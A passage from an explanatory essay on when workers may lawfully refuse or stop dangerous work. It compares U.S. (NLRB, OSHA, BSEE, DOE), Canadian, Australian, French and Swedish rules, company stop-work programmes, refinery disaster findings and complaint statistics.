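A Board judge ruled for the employees in 1987. The Board reversed her decision in 1992, but its members could not agree on a reason. Two of the four wanted proof either that conditions had recently become much worse, creating a substantial threat of imminent danger, or that past exposure was already so high that any more would pose an unacceptable risk. The second option was close to a last-chance test and would have required employees to know both their own doses and the dose at which the risk became unacceptable. A federal appeals court sent the case back in 1995 and told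 the Board to adopt a rule that a majority supported.

In 1999 the Board rejected the two members' test as too heavy a burden. For slow, cumulative dangers, it required its General Counsel, who brings such cases, to prove four things:

1. The employees believed in good faith that conditions were abnormally dangerous.
2. That belief contributed to the stoppage.
3. Ascertainable, objective evidence supported the belief.
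4. The perceived danger posed an immediate threat of harm to health or safety.

The Board gave "immediate" an unusual meaning, requiring a "presently existing, reasonable possibility" of serious illness, whether the illness was beginning or still to come. It did so because cumulative exposure seldom produces one moment when everybody obviously has to leave. It added that some employees might later turn out to have waited "far too long". The majority concluded that the employees met this test and could have their jobs back even if they had also wanted better pay.

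The Sixth Circuit upheld the test in 2002, deferring to the Board's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. (The U.S. Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 but left earlier decisions in place, so judges in other circuits may interpret section 502 without deferring to the Board.) The Sixth Circuit said that immediacy "defined so loosely" was not difficult to show. It accepted that the employees honestly feared the dust but found too little objective evidence to support their fear.

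The Board had relied on excessive dust at 11 work stations, prolonged use of respirators, radiation doses above the industry's average, and uranium in employees' urine. The judges thought the dust readings were weak evidence about anyone's health, and that respirators, if anything, made the work safer. Radiation doses had stayed below the legal limit of 5 rems a year since 1978, and regulators set such limits with a considerable margin for safety. The state could have closed the plant but had not. The judges thought this "must count for something", though it was not conclusive, since a regulator might move too slowly or not know all the facts.

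The point about safety margins is sound, because a dose above the industry average may still be low. The court's treatment of the urine samples is harder to defend. It said they were within the U.S. Army standard that the state had adopted, but it also recorded that 52 percent of employees had given at least one sample above that standard's notice level, and 19.5 percent at least one above its action level. A reasonable employee could be alarmed that nearly a fifth of the workforce had exceeded the action level, even though it is not a legal limit. Federal investigators compiled these figures after the walkout, although the union said TNS had already begun telling some employees that their levels were high.

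The court also partly restored the strict view of imminence that it had just allowed the Board to relax. The inspectors had reported no *immediate* threat, as one would expect with a slow poison, and the court weighed the inspectors' failure to act against the employees' evidence. An employee in the same position today should obtain his own exposure readings, compare them with the regulator's limits, and be ready to explain what the regulator has missed.

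TNS also won because the case had taken so long. The employees had walked out in 1981, the union had complained in 1982, and the Board's second decision came 17 years after that complaint. The judges thought it unfair to charge the company with back pay for all that time, so in July 2002 they set the decision aside without returning the case to the Board.

### Small and unknown probabilities

The probability of harm depends on the period being considered. Strahlendorf pointed out in *Ketcheson* that an event may be almost certain within five years but merely possible in the next five minutes. Suppose each shift carries a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident. Over 2,500 shifts, or about ten years' work, the chance of at least one is about 22 percent. An employer who calls today's risk tiny and a worker who calls the job deadly can therefore both be telling the truth. Canada's test for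 an imminent threat gives more weight to the risk per shift, while its test for a serious threat allows the risk over ten years to be considered.

Under Strahlendorf's approach, severity and probability must each reach some minimum, which he did not quantify, so severe harm cannot wholly make up for a low probability. An earlier Canadian appeal judgment had referred to both a "reasonable possibility" of harm and harm that is "more likely than not". A 30 percent chance of fatal cancer meets the first standard but not the second. Workers should not have to accept that risk, so "reasonable possibility" is the better standard, at least for severe harm.

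Rare failures usually fall short even of that. In *2018 OHSTC 14* (2018), the Canadian tribunal described an official's finding that a prison's alarm system posed no imminent threat. Only one recorded alarm had registered at the wrong location, and about 900 tests in a fortnight had not proved a malfunction. In *2021 OHSTC 2* (2021), an officer feared that a bullet fired from a gallery could pass through a dayroom window, and another official relied on *Ketcheson* to assess how likely harm was. In cases like these, a worker needs some reason to expect the failure, such as a second alarm registering at the wrong location or a failed test of the glass.

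A nurse may catch a virus in minutes, fall ill days later and, in most cases, recover. Under *Ketcheson* the virus would seldom be an imminent threat, because the illness does not begin within hours. But it could be a serious threat to a nurse with a weak immune system whose next patient has tested positive, since exposure is likely and severe illness is a realistic possibility. A worker who fears only that a colleague might be infected has a much weaker case. The Australian wording leads to a similar distinction, because the nurse has reason to expect an imminent exposure and the other worker may not.

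If the probability of harm is unknown because nobody has measured the hazard, the worker can ask for a measurement, and an employer's refusal makes the worker's fear more reasonable. Cases where experts disagree about what the measurements mean are harder. Australia's test is probably the most favorable to workers here, since a concern that some competent specialists share is hardly fanciful or irrational. The Canadian test requires an expectation of harm, so evidence that the harm cannot be ruled out may not be enough. Under section 502, *TNS* suggests that the regulator's limits will carry great weight even if specialists dispute them.

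### Exposure on Monday, an inspector on Thursday

Suppose that on a Monday morning a supervisor tells a worker to clean out a dust filter, a job that will take two days. The manufacturer's safety sheet warns that a few hours in that much dust without a suitable respirator carries a substantial risk of fatal lung disease, which typically appears after about ten years. The worker asks for a respirator, but the company has none. He calls the inspectorate, which can come on Thursday. The supervisor will not wait, so the worker refuses to do the job.

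In a second version, everything is the same except that the job starts on Friday, May 7, and the worker refuses on Monday. The table applies only each wording's closeness requirement and assumes that the worker's belief is honest and reasonable.

| Wording | Job starts Monday | Job starts Friday |
|---|---|---|
| OSH Act, section 13(a), read literally | Not met: the disease comes years after the inspection | Not met |
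| Section 13(a), as OSHA reads it for health hazards | Probably met: exposure comes before the inspection | Probably not met: OSHA can investigate first |
| Australia, section 84 | Met: exposure is immediate | Doubtful on Monday; met on Friday if he still has no respirator |
| ILO Convention 155, Article 13 | Met if "danger" includes the exposure | Probably not met on Monday |
| Canada, imminent threat | Not met: no harm within hours | Not met |
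| Canada, serious threat | Met, unless the company can find a respirator before he starts | Not met if the company can supply a respirator by Friday |
| Section 502, the Board's *TNS* test | Probably met | Probably not met: no present exposure |

In the Monday version, a worker who mentions only a disease in 2037 invites the reply that there is plenty of time.

Suppose the worker has cleaned the same filter without a respirator every month for six years and refuses for the first time on Monday. The next exposure is just as close. In Australia and Canada, his earlier silence does not defeat the refusal, though the employer may use it to question whether he is really afraid. Under OSHA's refusal rule, that silence could defeat the refusal because he has had six years to call OSHA.

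## Stopping work under company programmes that ask only for doubt

Employers must allow the refusals that the law protects, but they can allow more. Many companies in oil, chemicals and construction run stop-work programmes, which let anyone on site halt a job, including a colleague's, over a danger less certain and less immediate than a court would require.

### How a stoppage runs

SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, describes a typical programme, drawing on Eric Bertolet, safety manager at the contractor TOPCOR. The worker stops the job, preferably in a calm and helpful way, and says he is using his stop-work authority. He notifies the supervisor and everyone else affected, and they investigate together. If they all agree the job is safe as it stands, they thank him and carry on. If his concern is valid, they fill in a form and suspend the work while the company corrects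 the hazard and qualified people check the correction. A designated person then restarts the job and tells everyone what has changed. Managers also look for the underlying cause and tell the rest of the workforce what happened.

If the group agrees to resume while the worker who stopped the job still thinks it unsafe, Bertolet would give that worker another task "with absolutely no retribution". He thinks a programme must protect workers from all repercussions, because people hesitate to speak up when they are new to a crew or when their colleagues insist that they have always done the job this way.

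Company policies differ in the belief they require. Chevron's policy lets anyone halt a job if something unsafe "could result in an undesirable event". The condition must be unsafe, but the event need not be a death or an injury. The *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* at Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, goes further and lets everyone stop work when conditions "appear to pose a hazard". Neither policy mentions doubt, but doubt is often enough in practice. For example, a technician who cannot tell whether a pipe is still under pressure has no grounds for believing that it will kill him, but the pipe appears to pose a hazard until someone checks it.

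### Stop-work rules imposed by regulators

OSHA encourages stop-work programmes at companies that want its recognition as exemplary employers, but does not require them. Other American regulators require something similar for offshore oil, contractors at Energy Department sites and some chemical plants.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates oil and gas work in US federal waters, issued its stop-work rule, 30 CFR 250.1930, in April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Each operator must give all personnel the authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task when an imminent risk or danger exists. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

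BSEE defines an imminent risk as any condition or activity at the workplace that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious injury or significant damage to the environment. The definition has no time limit, so despite the word "imminent" it could cover a corroded pipe that may not burst for months. It also covers threats to the sea that endanger nobody on the platform.

The definition is less clear about honest mistakes, because it describes the condition of the workplace, not the worker's belief. The technician in the earlier pump example had seen an unsigned permit, but the safety valve was back in place. He could reasonably expect a gas leak only because he did not know about the valve. BSEE wants people to stop work quickly, so it would make sense to judge the risk by what the worker knew, but the rule does not specify this.

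Work may resume when the person with *ultimate work authority*, who is in charge of the whole facility, determines that there is no imminent risk. That person must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable but does not need the agreement of the worker who stopped the job. BSEE amended other sections of the same regulations in June 2026 but did not change this one.

The Energy Department's rule, 10 CFR 851.20, applies to contractors at its sites. In FindLaw's copy, a worker may decline a task if he reasonably believes that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to him and that there is too little time for the normal procedures. This test is close to OSHA's. A separate clause lets him stop work when he "discovers" that employees face imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards, as long as he acts in "a justifiable and responsible manner" and follows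 the site's procedures.

The better reading is that a reasonable mistake is acceptable both for stopping work and for declining a task, because the department tells contractors to set up procedures for doing either on the basis of a reasonable belief. The clause on stopping is less clear, since it does not mention belief and the word "discovers" might suggest that the danger has to be real. The poster that contractors must display, the Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), understates the requirement by omitting the word "reasonable". It says that workers may decline a task because of "a belief" that it poses an imminent risk, so someone who relied on it could refuse sincerely and still fail the test.

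California's rule for refineries followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged the state to let workers stop anything "perceived to be unsafe" until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. The rule California adopted in 2017 is narrower. Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm, or recommend shutting down a unit, but only the qualified operator in charge may shut it down.

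The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar division in its 2024 *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, which concerns releases of dangerous chemicals. On February 24, 2026, under a new administration, the agency proposed amending that rule in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. Law firms describe the proposal's effect on stop-work authority differently. Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* and Williams Mullen both say the agency would rescind the stop-work provisions altogether, while Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes only a limit on the documents that companies must keep about that authority. The difference matters to workers because a company that no longer has to document stop-work authority may still have to grant it. The proposal changes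 nothing until the agency issues a final rule, so an employee at a chemical plant would need to check whether it has done so before relying on the 2024 provisions.

| Programme or rule | Who may stop work | On what basis | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company programme, as SHRM describes it | Anyone on site | A condition or behaviour that the worker perceives as unsafe | A designated person |
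| Offshore, 30 CFR 250.1930 | All personnel | A condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious harm or significant environmental harm | The person with ultimate work authority |
| Energy Department, 10 CFR 851.20 | Any worker at a covered site | A reasonable belief in an imminent risk or other serious hazard | Whoever the site's procedures name |
| California refineries | The qualified operator of a unit; others may refuse a task or recommend a shutdown | For a refusal, a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm | Whoever the plant's procedures name |

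### When the policy promises more than the law

A worker who stops a job under company policy is at first doing what his employer asked. David Pasula, the miner who lost his case after telling colleagues that nobody would operate his machine, might well have been acting within a modern stop-work policy when he said it. His legal position would have changed once someone with authority declared the machine safe and ordered the crew to restart it. A worker who still declines at that point is refusing work, and he may need to meet a much stricter test.

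Suppose a rigger hears an unfamiliar creak as a crane lifts a load, and he stops the lift because he does not know what the noise means. The supervisor inspects the crane, finds nothing wrong and wants to continue. The rigger is still uneasy but cannot say why. His doubt was enough to stop the lift under the company's policy. If he keeps refusing, though, he will probably fail OSHA's test, because an unexplained creak is weak grounds for fearing death after the inspection. He may also have had time to call OSHA while the crane stood idle.

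If the company then dismisses him, he often cannot get his job back by relying on the policy alone. Most American employees without a union contract work *at will*, which means the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Courts in many states will enforce a clear promise in a staff handbook, but employers often state in the handbook that it is not a contract, which can defeat the claim. Union members have more protection because their contracts usually require just cause for dismissal. An arbitrator would be reluctant to find just cause for dismissing a worker who used authority the company had given him. In Britain, an employee with enough service could bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim and argue that no reasonable employer dismisses people for following its own policy.

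The policy may also help the rigger claim under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act that the company punished him for making a report, since he had to tell his supervisor why he was stopping the lift. The employer can hardly call the original stoppage insubordination when its own policy allowed it, so if it dismisses him on that ground, an investigator may suspect that the real reason was his report. But the policy does not make a doubt count as a reasonable fear of death. He should therefore say what he thinks might happen, such as the load falling, and not only that he is using his stop-work authority.

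A regulator's stop-work rule does not necessarily give the worker a remedy either. If an offshore operator has no proper stop-work procedure, BSEE can cite it, fine it or begin to disqualify it from operating, but these penalties do not pay the worker's lost wages.

Contractors' employees at Energy Department sites can also seek protection under a separate regulation on retaliation, which covers refusals based on a reasonable fear of serious injury to the employee, colleagues or the public (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). According to CustomsMobile's *Reasonable fear of serious injury*, which reproduces the definition as it stood in 2025, a fear qualifies if a reasonable person would conclude that there is a substantial risk of a serious accident, or if the employee lacks the training or skills to take part safely. The definition does not require the danger to be imminent, so someone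 who fails the test for declining work under 851.20 might still win a retaliation complaint.

### Why workers keep going

On August 6, 2012, a pipe carrying hot, flammable liquid began to leak at Chevron's Richmond refinery in California. Managers kept the unit running while staff removed insulation from the pipe, which then ruptured and caused a major fire. The Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that some of the people involved were uncomfortable with the operation and some recommended a shutdown. None of them formally used their stop-work authority. One employee gave his opinion and walked away because he thought the decision belonged to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to reconsider. When a manager replied that it was an emergency, the employee gave up because he did not want to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

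These employees had more than enough doubt to justify stopping work under Chevron's policy. The investigators noted that workers at the same refinery had used the policy successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong equipment or worked at height without proper precautions. In those cases a worker can usually point to a rule. Stopping work at the leaking pipe would have required a worker to overrule more senior people on a question of judgement during an emergency, and would have shut down a whole unit.

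The board had reached a similar conclusion about a 1999 fire that killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, also in California. Tosco's managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The investigators answered that a worker might have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions when idle contractors and equipment were already costing money. They thought good planning before the job would have been more effective.

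According to Insurance Journal (2015), Chevron rejected part of the Richmond findings, saying that the board had misrepresented the refinery's safety culture and that several of the company's own surveys showed that employees and contractors felt supported. But East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* reports that surveys found workers reluctant to use their stop-work authority. Both findings may be accurate, since an employee can feel supported in everyday matters and still hesitate to shut down a refinery unit.

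The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both let any employee stop work. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) thought this gave little protection against a blowout, because workers will not stop an operation they don't realise is dangerous. Most frontline workers on the rig had said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but their supervisors were less confident, and one person remarked that "they don't know what they don't know".

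A low threshold does not help workers who have no doubts about a job. The board therefore called stop-work rules a weak substitute for involving workers in planning. It criticised BSEE's rule on job safety analyses, which lets a supervisor list a job's hazards without the crew's help and then have the crew sign the list. It also recommended elected safety representatives, whom British offshore workers have had since 1989. In Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, Eddie Greer, of a body that certifies safety professionals, says that even long-serving employees may be so comfortable in the job that they fail to recognise a danger.

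Disasters are a biased sample because investigators rarely write about the times somebody stopped a job and no accident followed. Studies of ordinary work help correct for this. The board's Chevron report cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They held back because they worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or because they thought they could not stop the act effectively.

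In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping work depends on procedures, technical conditions and relations with colleagues as well as a worker's willingness. Workers were less likely to stop if they feared other people's reactions, disagreed about the risk or thought they would not be believed. Experience and job security also affected the decision. Support from managers and the team helped, as did a written policy, which workers could cite as their reason for stopping.

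Focus groups record what people say about stopping work, which may differ from what they do. David Provan, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that his team had never watched anyone make a stop-work decision.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws mainly on the time Havinga spent with six repair crews during three months inside a water company. He counted a stoppage whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the planned time with its usual members, or decided not to. By that measure, more than half of the days he observed included a stoppage. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs.

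The crews rarely thought of stopping a job as a safety decision. They stopped because another team had better tools, because the job needed more people, or because they would have had to cut off customers' water at dinner time. Nobody asked them to justify handing a job over. Havinga saw a safety checklist lead to a stoppage only once, when an operator found that his job was beside a railway line and needed a railway observer. The operator knew this requirement without opening the checklist. Crews ignored some other checklist items because they thought nobody could comply with them, so the next crew would face the same problem.

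The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Havinga's definition of stopping work includes a plumber going back for a larger excavator, so his figures are weak evidence of how often people stop when they fear for their lives. On the podcast he agreed that hard decisions probably exist as well. The crews he studied could stop easily because another crew would usually finish the job, whereas the workers at Richmond would have had to shut down the unit. When a job was urgent and no replacement was available, Havinga's crews tended to carry on too.

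A company can therefore make stopping easier by arranging an alternative in advance, such as a second team or a different tool. For emergencies, the Chemical Safety Board preferred fixed criteria. Chevron has since adopted a procedure for leaks that helps staff decide how to respond. If a company decides in advance which leaks require a shutdown, the employee at the pipe only has to recognise one of them, without having to persuade anyone of the risk. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, describes a proposal to go further and require people throughout the company to confirm that a job is safe before it starts.

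### The risk of needless stoppages

An employer may reasonably object that workers who need only a doubt to stop work will stop it without good reason. Even honest stoppages caused problems at the water company, where another crew had to make a second trip and an unfinished job could leave an open hole that endangered the public. A worker might also use the policy to delay a job he dislikes, and a manager who suspects this has little evidence to judge by if the policy requires only a doubt.

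None of the studies above counted needless stoppages, so there is no good estimate of how common they are. The available evidence mostly suggests that workers stop work too rarely. The survey found that workers let most unsafe acts pass, and the employees at Richmond kept quiet or backed down although the policy allowed them to stop the work. This does not rule out needless stoppages, since the same workforce could stop too often over loose handrails and too rarely over leaking pipes. Bertolet thinks companies should use stop-work authority sparingly, but he treats frequent stoppages as a sign of bigger safety problems at the company and does not suggest that workers are abusing the policy.

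Stopping work can also be worthwhile even if it usually turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose pausing a job for half an hour costs $5,000, and the accident it might prevent would cost $50 million. If a check is certain to find the danger, the pause pays for itself whenever the chance of an accident is above one in 10,000. If the check would find it only half the time, the chance has to be above one in 5,000. A worker facing such odds would struggle to convince a court that he reasonably expected to die, but his employer should still want him to stop.

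If stopping means shutting down a whole plant at a cost of $5 million, the chance of the same accident has to be above one in ten to justify it, even if the shutdown is certain to prevent the accident. A company can reasonably ask for more than a doubt before a shutdown of that size, as California does by reserving the decision for a qualified operator. The company can still let anyone pause a smaller job on a doubt, if someone competent checks the danger quickly. If checks take hours, each false alarm costs more and colleagues have more reason to resent the person who raised it.

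## Getting a ruling after a refusal

A rigger who keeps refusing to work after his supervisor has checked the crane needs a ruling from someone else. In the United States and France, he learns whether the law protected him only after refusing, and often only after his employer has punished him. In Ontario and Sweden, a government inspector can rule while the work is stopped.

### Complaining to OSHA afterwards

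An American worker whose employer punishes him for refusing dangerous work has 30 days to complain to OSHA, which he can do by telephone without filling in a form. A worker who first spends five weeks trying to change his employer's mind may lose his claim.

OSHA then looks for conduct that the Act protects, harm to the worker and a causal link between the two, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Retaliation Claims Under Section 11(c)*. A refusal counts as protected conduct only if it meets the five conditions. If OSHA finds retaliation, it may negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the Secretary of Labor may sue the employer in federal court for reinstatement and lost wages. If OSHA finds no retaliation, it dismisses the complaint, according to J. J. Keller's *Results of the investigation*.

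Section 11(c) does not let the worker bring that suit himself. Roger Wood, the electrician at the chemical weapons plant, waited five years for OSHA's final decision, and the courts then declined to make the Labor Department sue for him. Some of the other laws that OSHA enforces let workers go to court themselves if the agency takes too long to decide. In fiscal year 2023, 15 railway workers and six truck drivers did so. A worker with only a section 11(c) claim must rely on state whistleblower laws or a state claim for wrongful dismissal, which vary a good deal.

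Even a worker who wins may not get paid for the hours he refused to work. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Whirlpool*. A worker who offered to do another job has a stronger claim to those wages, because his employer chose to leave him idle. Wages lost because he was later fired are easier to claim, since they result from the retaliation.

OSHA publishes figures on how section 11(c) complaints end:

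| Fiscal year | Complaints decided | Retaliation found | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,757 | 20 | 490 | 870 | 377 |
| 2019 | 2,018 | 14 | 545 | 1,067 | 392 |
| 2020 | 2,137 | 20 | 624 | 1,082 | 411 |
| 2021 | 2,263 | 21 | 598 | 1,240 | 404 |
| 2022 | 2,094 | 18 | 511 | 1,157 | 408 |
| 2023 | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 |

Over the six years, OSHA found retaliation in 105 of 12,957 complaints, fewer than one in a hundred. Workers were much more likely to reach a settlement with their employer, which happened in about 27 percent of complaints. Another 54 percent were dismissed, and that share rose from 50 percent in 2018 to 58 percent in 2023.

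These figures cover every kind of section 11(c) complaint, including those from people who reported a hazard but did not refuse work, so the rate for refusals alone could be higher or lower. They also leave out complaints that OSHA closed at screening, which included well over a hundred refusals a year in the years covered by the 2016 memorandum. As of May 2026, the latest year in OSHA's *Data and Statistics* was still 2023.

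The wait is unlikely to get much shorter. According to JD Supra, a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would have OSHA keep 76 people, about 67 percent of its current whistleblower staff, to handle retaliation claims under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Those claims made up 62 to 76 percent of the cases OSHA opened from 2018 to 2023, so each investigator would have about as many cases as before.

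### Withdrawing from danger in France

French workers also have to wait for a ruling, but the law gives more to those who win. Under article L4131-1 of the Labour Code, a worker who has a reasonable ground for thinking that his situation poses a grave and imminent danger to his life or health must alert his employer at once, and may then withdraw. He may also withdraw if he notices a defect in a protective system. *Article L4131-1 du Code du travail* (2022), from the construction industry's safety body, OPPBTP, explains that the employer may not ask him to return while the danger lasts.

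French law settles the question of pay that the U.S. Supreme Court left open. OPPBTP's *Article L4131-3 du Code du travail* (2022) reproduces the rule that an employer may not punish a worker or group of workers who had a reasonable ground for withdrawing, or deduct from their wages. Jubert and Tomasso (2021) note that a dismissal for a legitimate withdrawal is void. They also cite eight appeal rulings from 2019 on asbestos as an example of an imminent danger whose damage comes later, an idea close to Mrs Justice Eady's remark in *Goldstein*.

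The worker's protection depends on a judge agreeing afterwards that his ground was reasonable. INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, describes a group of bus drivers who withdrew because they felt unsafe. They had been attacked in the past, and a colleague on another line had been attacked a few days earlier. They lost because nothing suggested that an attack was about to happen on their own line. CGT's *Droit de retrait au travail*, a trade union's guide, warns members that the right is binary, and that a worker whose withdrawal turns out not to be legitimate may lose pay, face discipline or lose his job. That overstates the importance of being right about the danger, since a reasonable mistake is still protected, but a worker deciding whether to withdraw does have to guess what a judge will think.

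### What Canadian arbitrators did with refusals

Canadian arbitrators and labour boards also rule after a refusal, when an employer has disciplined someone for it. Harcourt and Harcourt (2000) examined 272 of these decisions in *When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected*. They hypothesized that the boards treated the right to refuse as secondary to management's right to manage, and the decisions supported this. The right was very restricted, and employees had to satisfy many rigid conditions to escape discipline.

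Sentes made much the same complaint in 1977, so the problem apparently persisted after Canadian legislators passed statutes to protect refusals. Neither study has a representative sample of refusals. Most refusals never reach an arbitrator, because the employer fixes the hazard, the worker goes back, or the two sides settle. The 272 decisions are therefore poor evidence of how a typical refusal ends, though they are good evidence of how arbitrators reason about the cases they hear.

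### Ontario's two stages

Ontario workers can get a ruling without first being disciplined. They may refuse work if they have "reason to believe" that it is likely to endanger them or another worker. CCOHS's *Health and Safety Legislation in Canada*, an official guide, gives the same threshold for Canada generally. After the worker tells the supervisor the reason for refusing, the employer must investigate at once, with the worker and a worker representative present.

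The matter often ends there. To keep refusing, the worker must now have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the danger remains. Somebody then calls a provincial inspector, who investigates and decides whether the work is likely to endanger anyone.

The two phrases are close in meaning, and a lawyer could argue about the difference, but their order is easier to understand. At the first stage the worker may have only a smell or an odd noise to go on, while at the second he has seen what the employer found and needs to answer it. If the supervisor has taken a gas reading in front of him, the worker might say that the meter was out of date or held in the wrong place. The rigger in the crane example, who heard a creak he couldn't explain, would pass the first stage but might fail the second if an inspection found nothing.

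While waiting for the inspector, the employer may give the worker reasonable alternative work or, if that is impracticable, other directions that are not a reprisal. According to Littler, a law firm, the employer may assign the refused job to someone else only after telling that person, in front of a workers' representative, about the refusal and the reasons for it.

Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met, the issue will be treated as a complaint* explains that some workers cannot refuse work if refusing would directly endanger another person's life, health or safety. The ministry investigates their concerns as complaints instead.

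Disputes over discipline can still arise after an inspector's ruling. In August 2025, an Ontario arbitrator decided a case between the United Steelworkers and PepsiCo Foods Canada over discipline after a refusal. OHS Insider (2025) used the case to remind employers that disciplining a worker for a lawful refusal is a violation.

As the pandemic began, work refusals in Ontario rose from an average of fewer than four a week in January and February 2020 to 83 in one week of mid-March. By late April, according to the Toronto Star's *Many Ontario workers are trying to refuse work due to COVID-19 fears* (2020), workers had made 213 refusals over the virus and the labour ministry had upheld none. The newspaper also reported that the ministry had quietly set up an internal committee to oversee how its inspectors enforced the law during the outbreak.

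By early June, Ontario's ministry had accepted one refusal. Quebec had accepted 22, Global News (2020) reported, although more than three-quarters of the two provinces' 5,700 virus-related complaints came from Ontario. Differences in workers' judgment presumably don't explain the whole gap. The provinces applied their own criteria, and Ontario's ministry read its criteria strictly. It told PressProgress that the hazard had to be present at the time of the refusal, and that inspectors had treated some refusals as complaints because the virus had not been in the workplace.

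This ruling is hard to defend as a standard for what workers could reasonably believe in March 2020, when few could get tested and people without symptoms could spread the virus. A worker beside a coughing colleague could not show that the virus was present. The ruling is easier to understand as a decision on whether to keep a workplace shut.

In early 2022, after Ontario's schools reopened, 610 CKTB's *Some Ontario teachers are refusing work over COVID-19 safety concerns* reported 11 refusals in one week in four school board areas. Five were resolved by the following Monday, but each may have been upheld by the inspector, dropped by the teacher or settled by the school changing something. One week in a few schools is also weak evidence of what inspectors in the rest of the province have done since.

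### Sweden's halted jobs

In Sweden, the safety representative has the power to stop work, not just refuse it. *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, guidance from the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), sets out the procedure. The danger to life or health must be serious and immediate. The representative tells the employer that he has stopped the work and why, and puts the reasons in writing. If the employer agrees about the danger, it fixes the problem and work resumes when the representative is satisfied, without anyone having to notify the authority.

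An employer who disagrees with the refusal calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or lets the employer resume it at once. Each side then has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court.

The statute expressly exempts the representative from paying for any damage that the stoppage causes. Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a form for recording stoppages, includes the text of this exemption. It also has questions about what could happen if the work went on, whether the representative spoke to management first, and what management thought and why. A representative who fills it in on the spot has recorded most of what a court would later want to know about his belief.

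Employers referred 112 stoppages to Arbetsmiljöverket in 2025, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*. There were 76 in 2024, 90 in 2023, and 103 in both 2022 and 2021. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the 2025 cases and education for 19. The most common reasons across all sectors were threats and violence and problems with the indoor environment, whereas most refusal cases involve hazards such as falling loads and gas leaks.

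The authority carried out 51 inspections for those 112 cases. In many of the others, it got the two sides to agree on a solution, so it neither inspected nor ruled. It decided some from documents and telephone calls. The report does not give the share of stoppages that the authority upheld. Its figures also leave out stoppages that employers accepted, which probably include those over the clearest dangers.

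### Why a rejected refusal may still be reasonable

An inspector who arrives at a halted job decides whether the work can safely continue, while an arbitrator or judge who reviews a dismissal decides what the worker could reasonably have believed when he refused. If a worker flees the harmless green gas, the inspector would be right to rule that the job is safe, and the arbitrator would be right to rule that the worker's belief was reasonable.

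The inspector also examines the workplace later than the worker did, and with better instruments. The employer may have repaired the fault by then, sometimes because of the refusal, so the inspector may correctly find no danger even though there was one when the worker refused.

An inspector who rules on whether the danger was real can reject most refusals even when all of them were justified. Suppose five electricians are each told to handle a cable that might be live, and each knows that about one in five such cables is live. All five refuse. An inspector with a meter finds one live cable and four dead ones, and so rejects 80 percent of the refusals. Every electrician was right to refuse, because nobody should take a one in five chance of electrocution.

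Canada's federal government overlooked this when it narrowed its legal definition of danger in 2014. Mondaq's *OHS Month Part 2 Unsafe Work Refusals Now Narrower For Federal Workers* quotes a consultation paper in which the government justified the change largely on the grounds that over 80 percent of refusals from 2003 to 2013 had turned out to involve no danger, "even after appeals". That figure would be the same whether all those workers had behaved like the electricians or most of them had been shirking. Telling the difference would require looking at what the workers knew.

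The opposite mistake is also possible. If a worker invents a hazard to avoid a dull job and the inspector happens to find a real one, the authorities would record the refusal as upheld even though it was made in bad faith.

A rejected refusal can still do some good. When a refusal doesn't meet the criteria, Ontario inspectors investigate it as a complaint. The ministry had issued 23 stop-work orders over the virus by the time it had upheld a single refusal. Low, a lawyer interviewed by Legal Matters Canada, said that inspectors had overwhelmingly sided with employers, but that employees who thought their work was unsafe should not be deterred from refusing, because a refusal draws attention to the problem.

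### Who bears the cost of waiting

Under section 11(c), delay harms the worker more than the employer. Suppose an employer dismisses a worker for refusing and the case settles a year later. The worker has gone about 250 working days without that wage, and has had to pay rent without knowing whether he will recover any of it. The employer has lost a few hours' work and may have had a replacement by the end of the week. It may eventually pay a year's wages, but on the figures above it will more often pay nothing. A worker who understands this will refuse only if he is very sure, which is more than the law requires.

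A worker in France takes a similar risk by refusing, but he keeps his wages if the ruling is in his favor. The employer also has a stronger reason to check the danger before punishing him.

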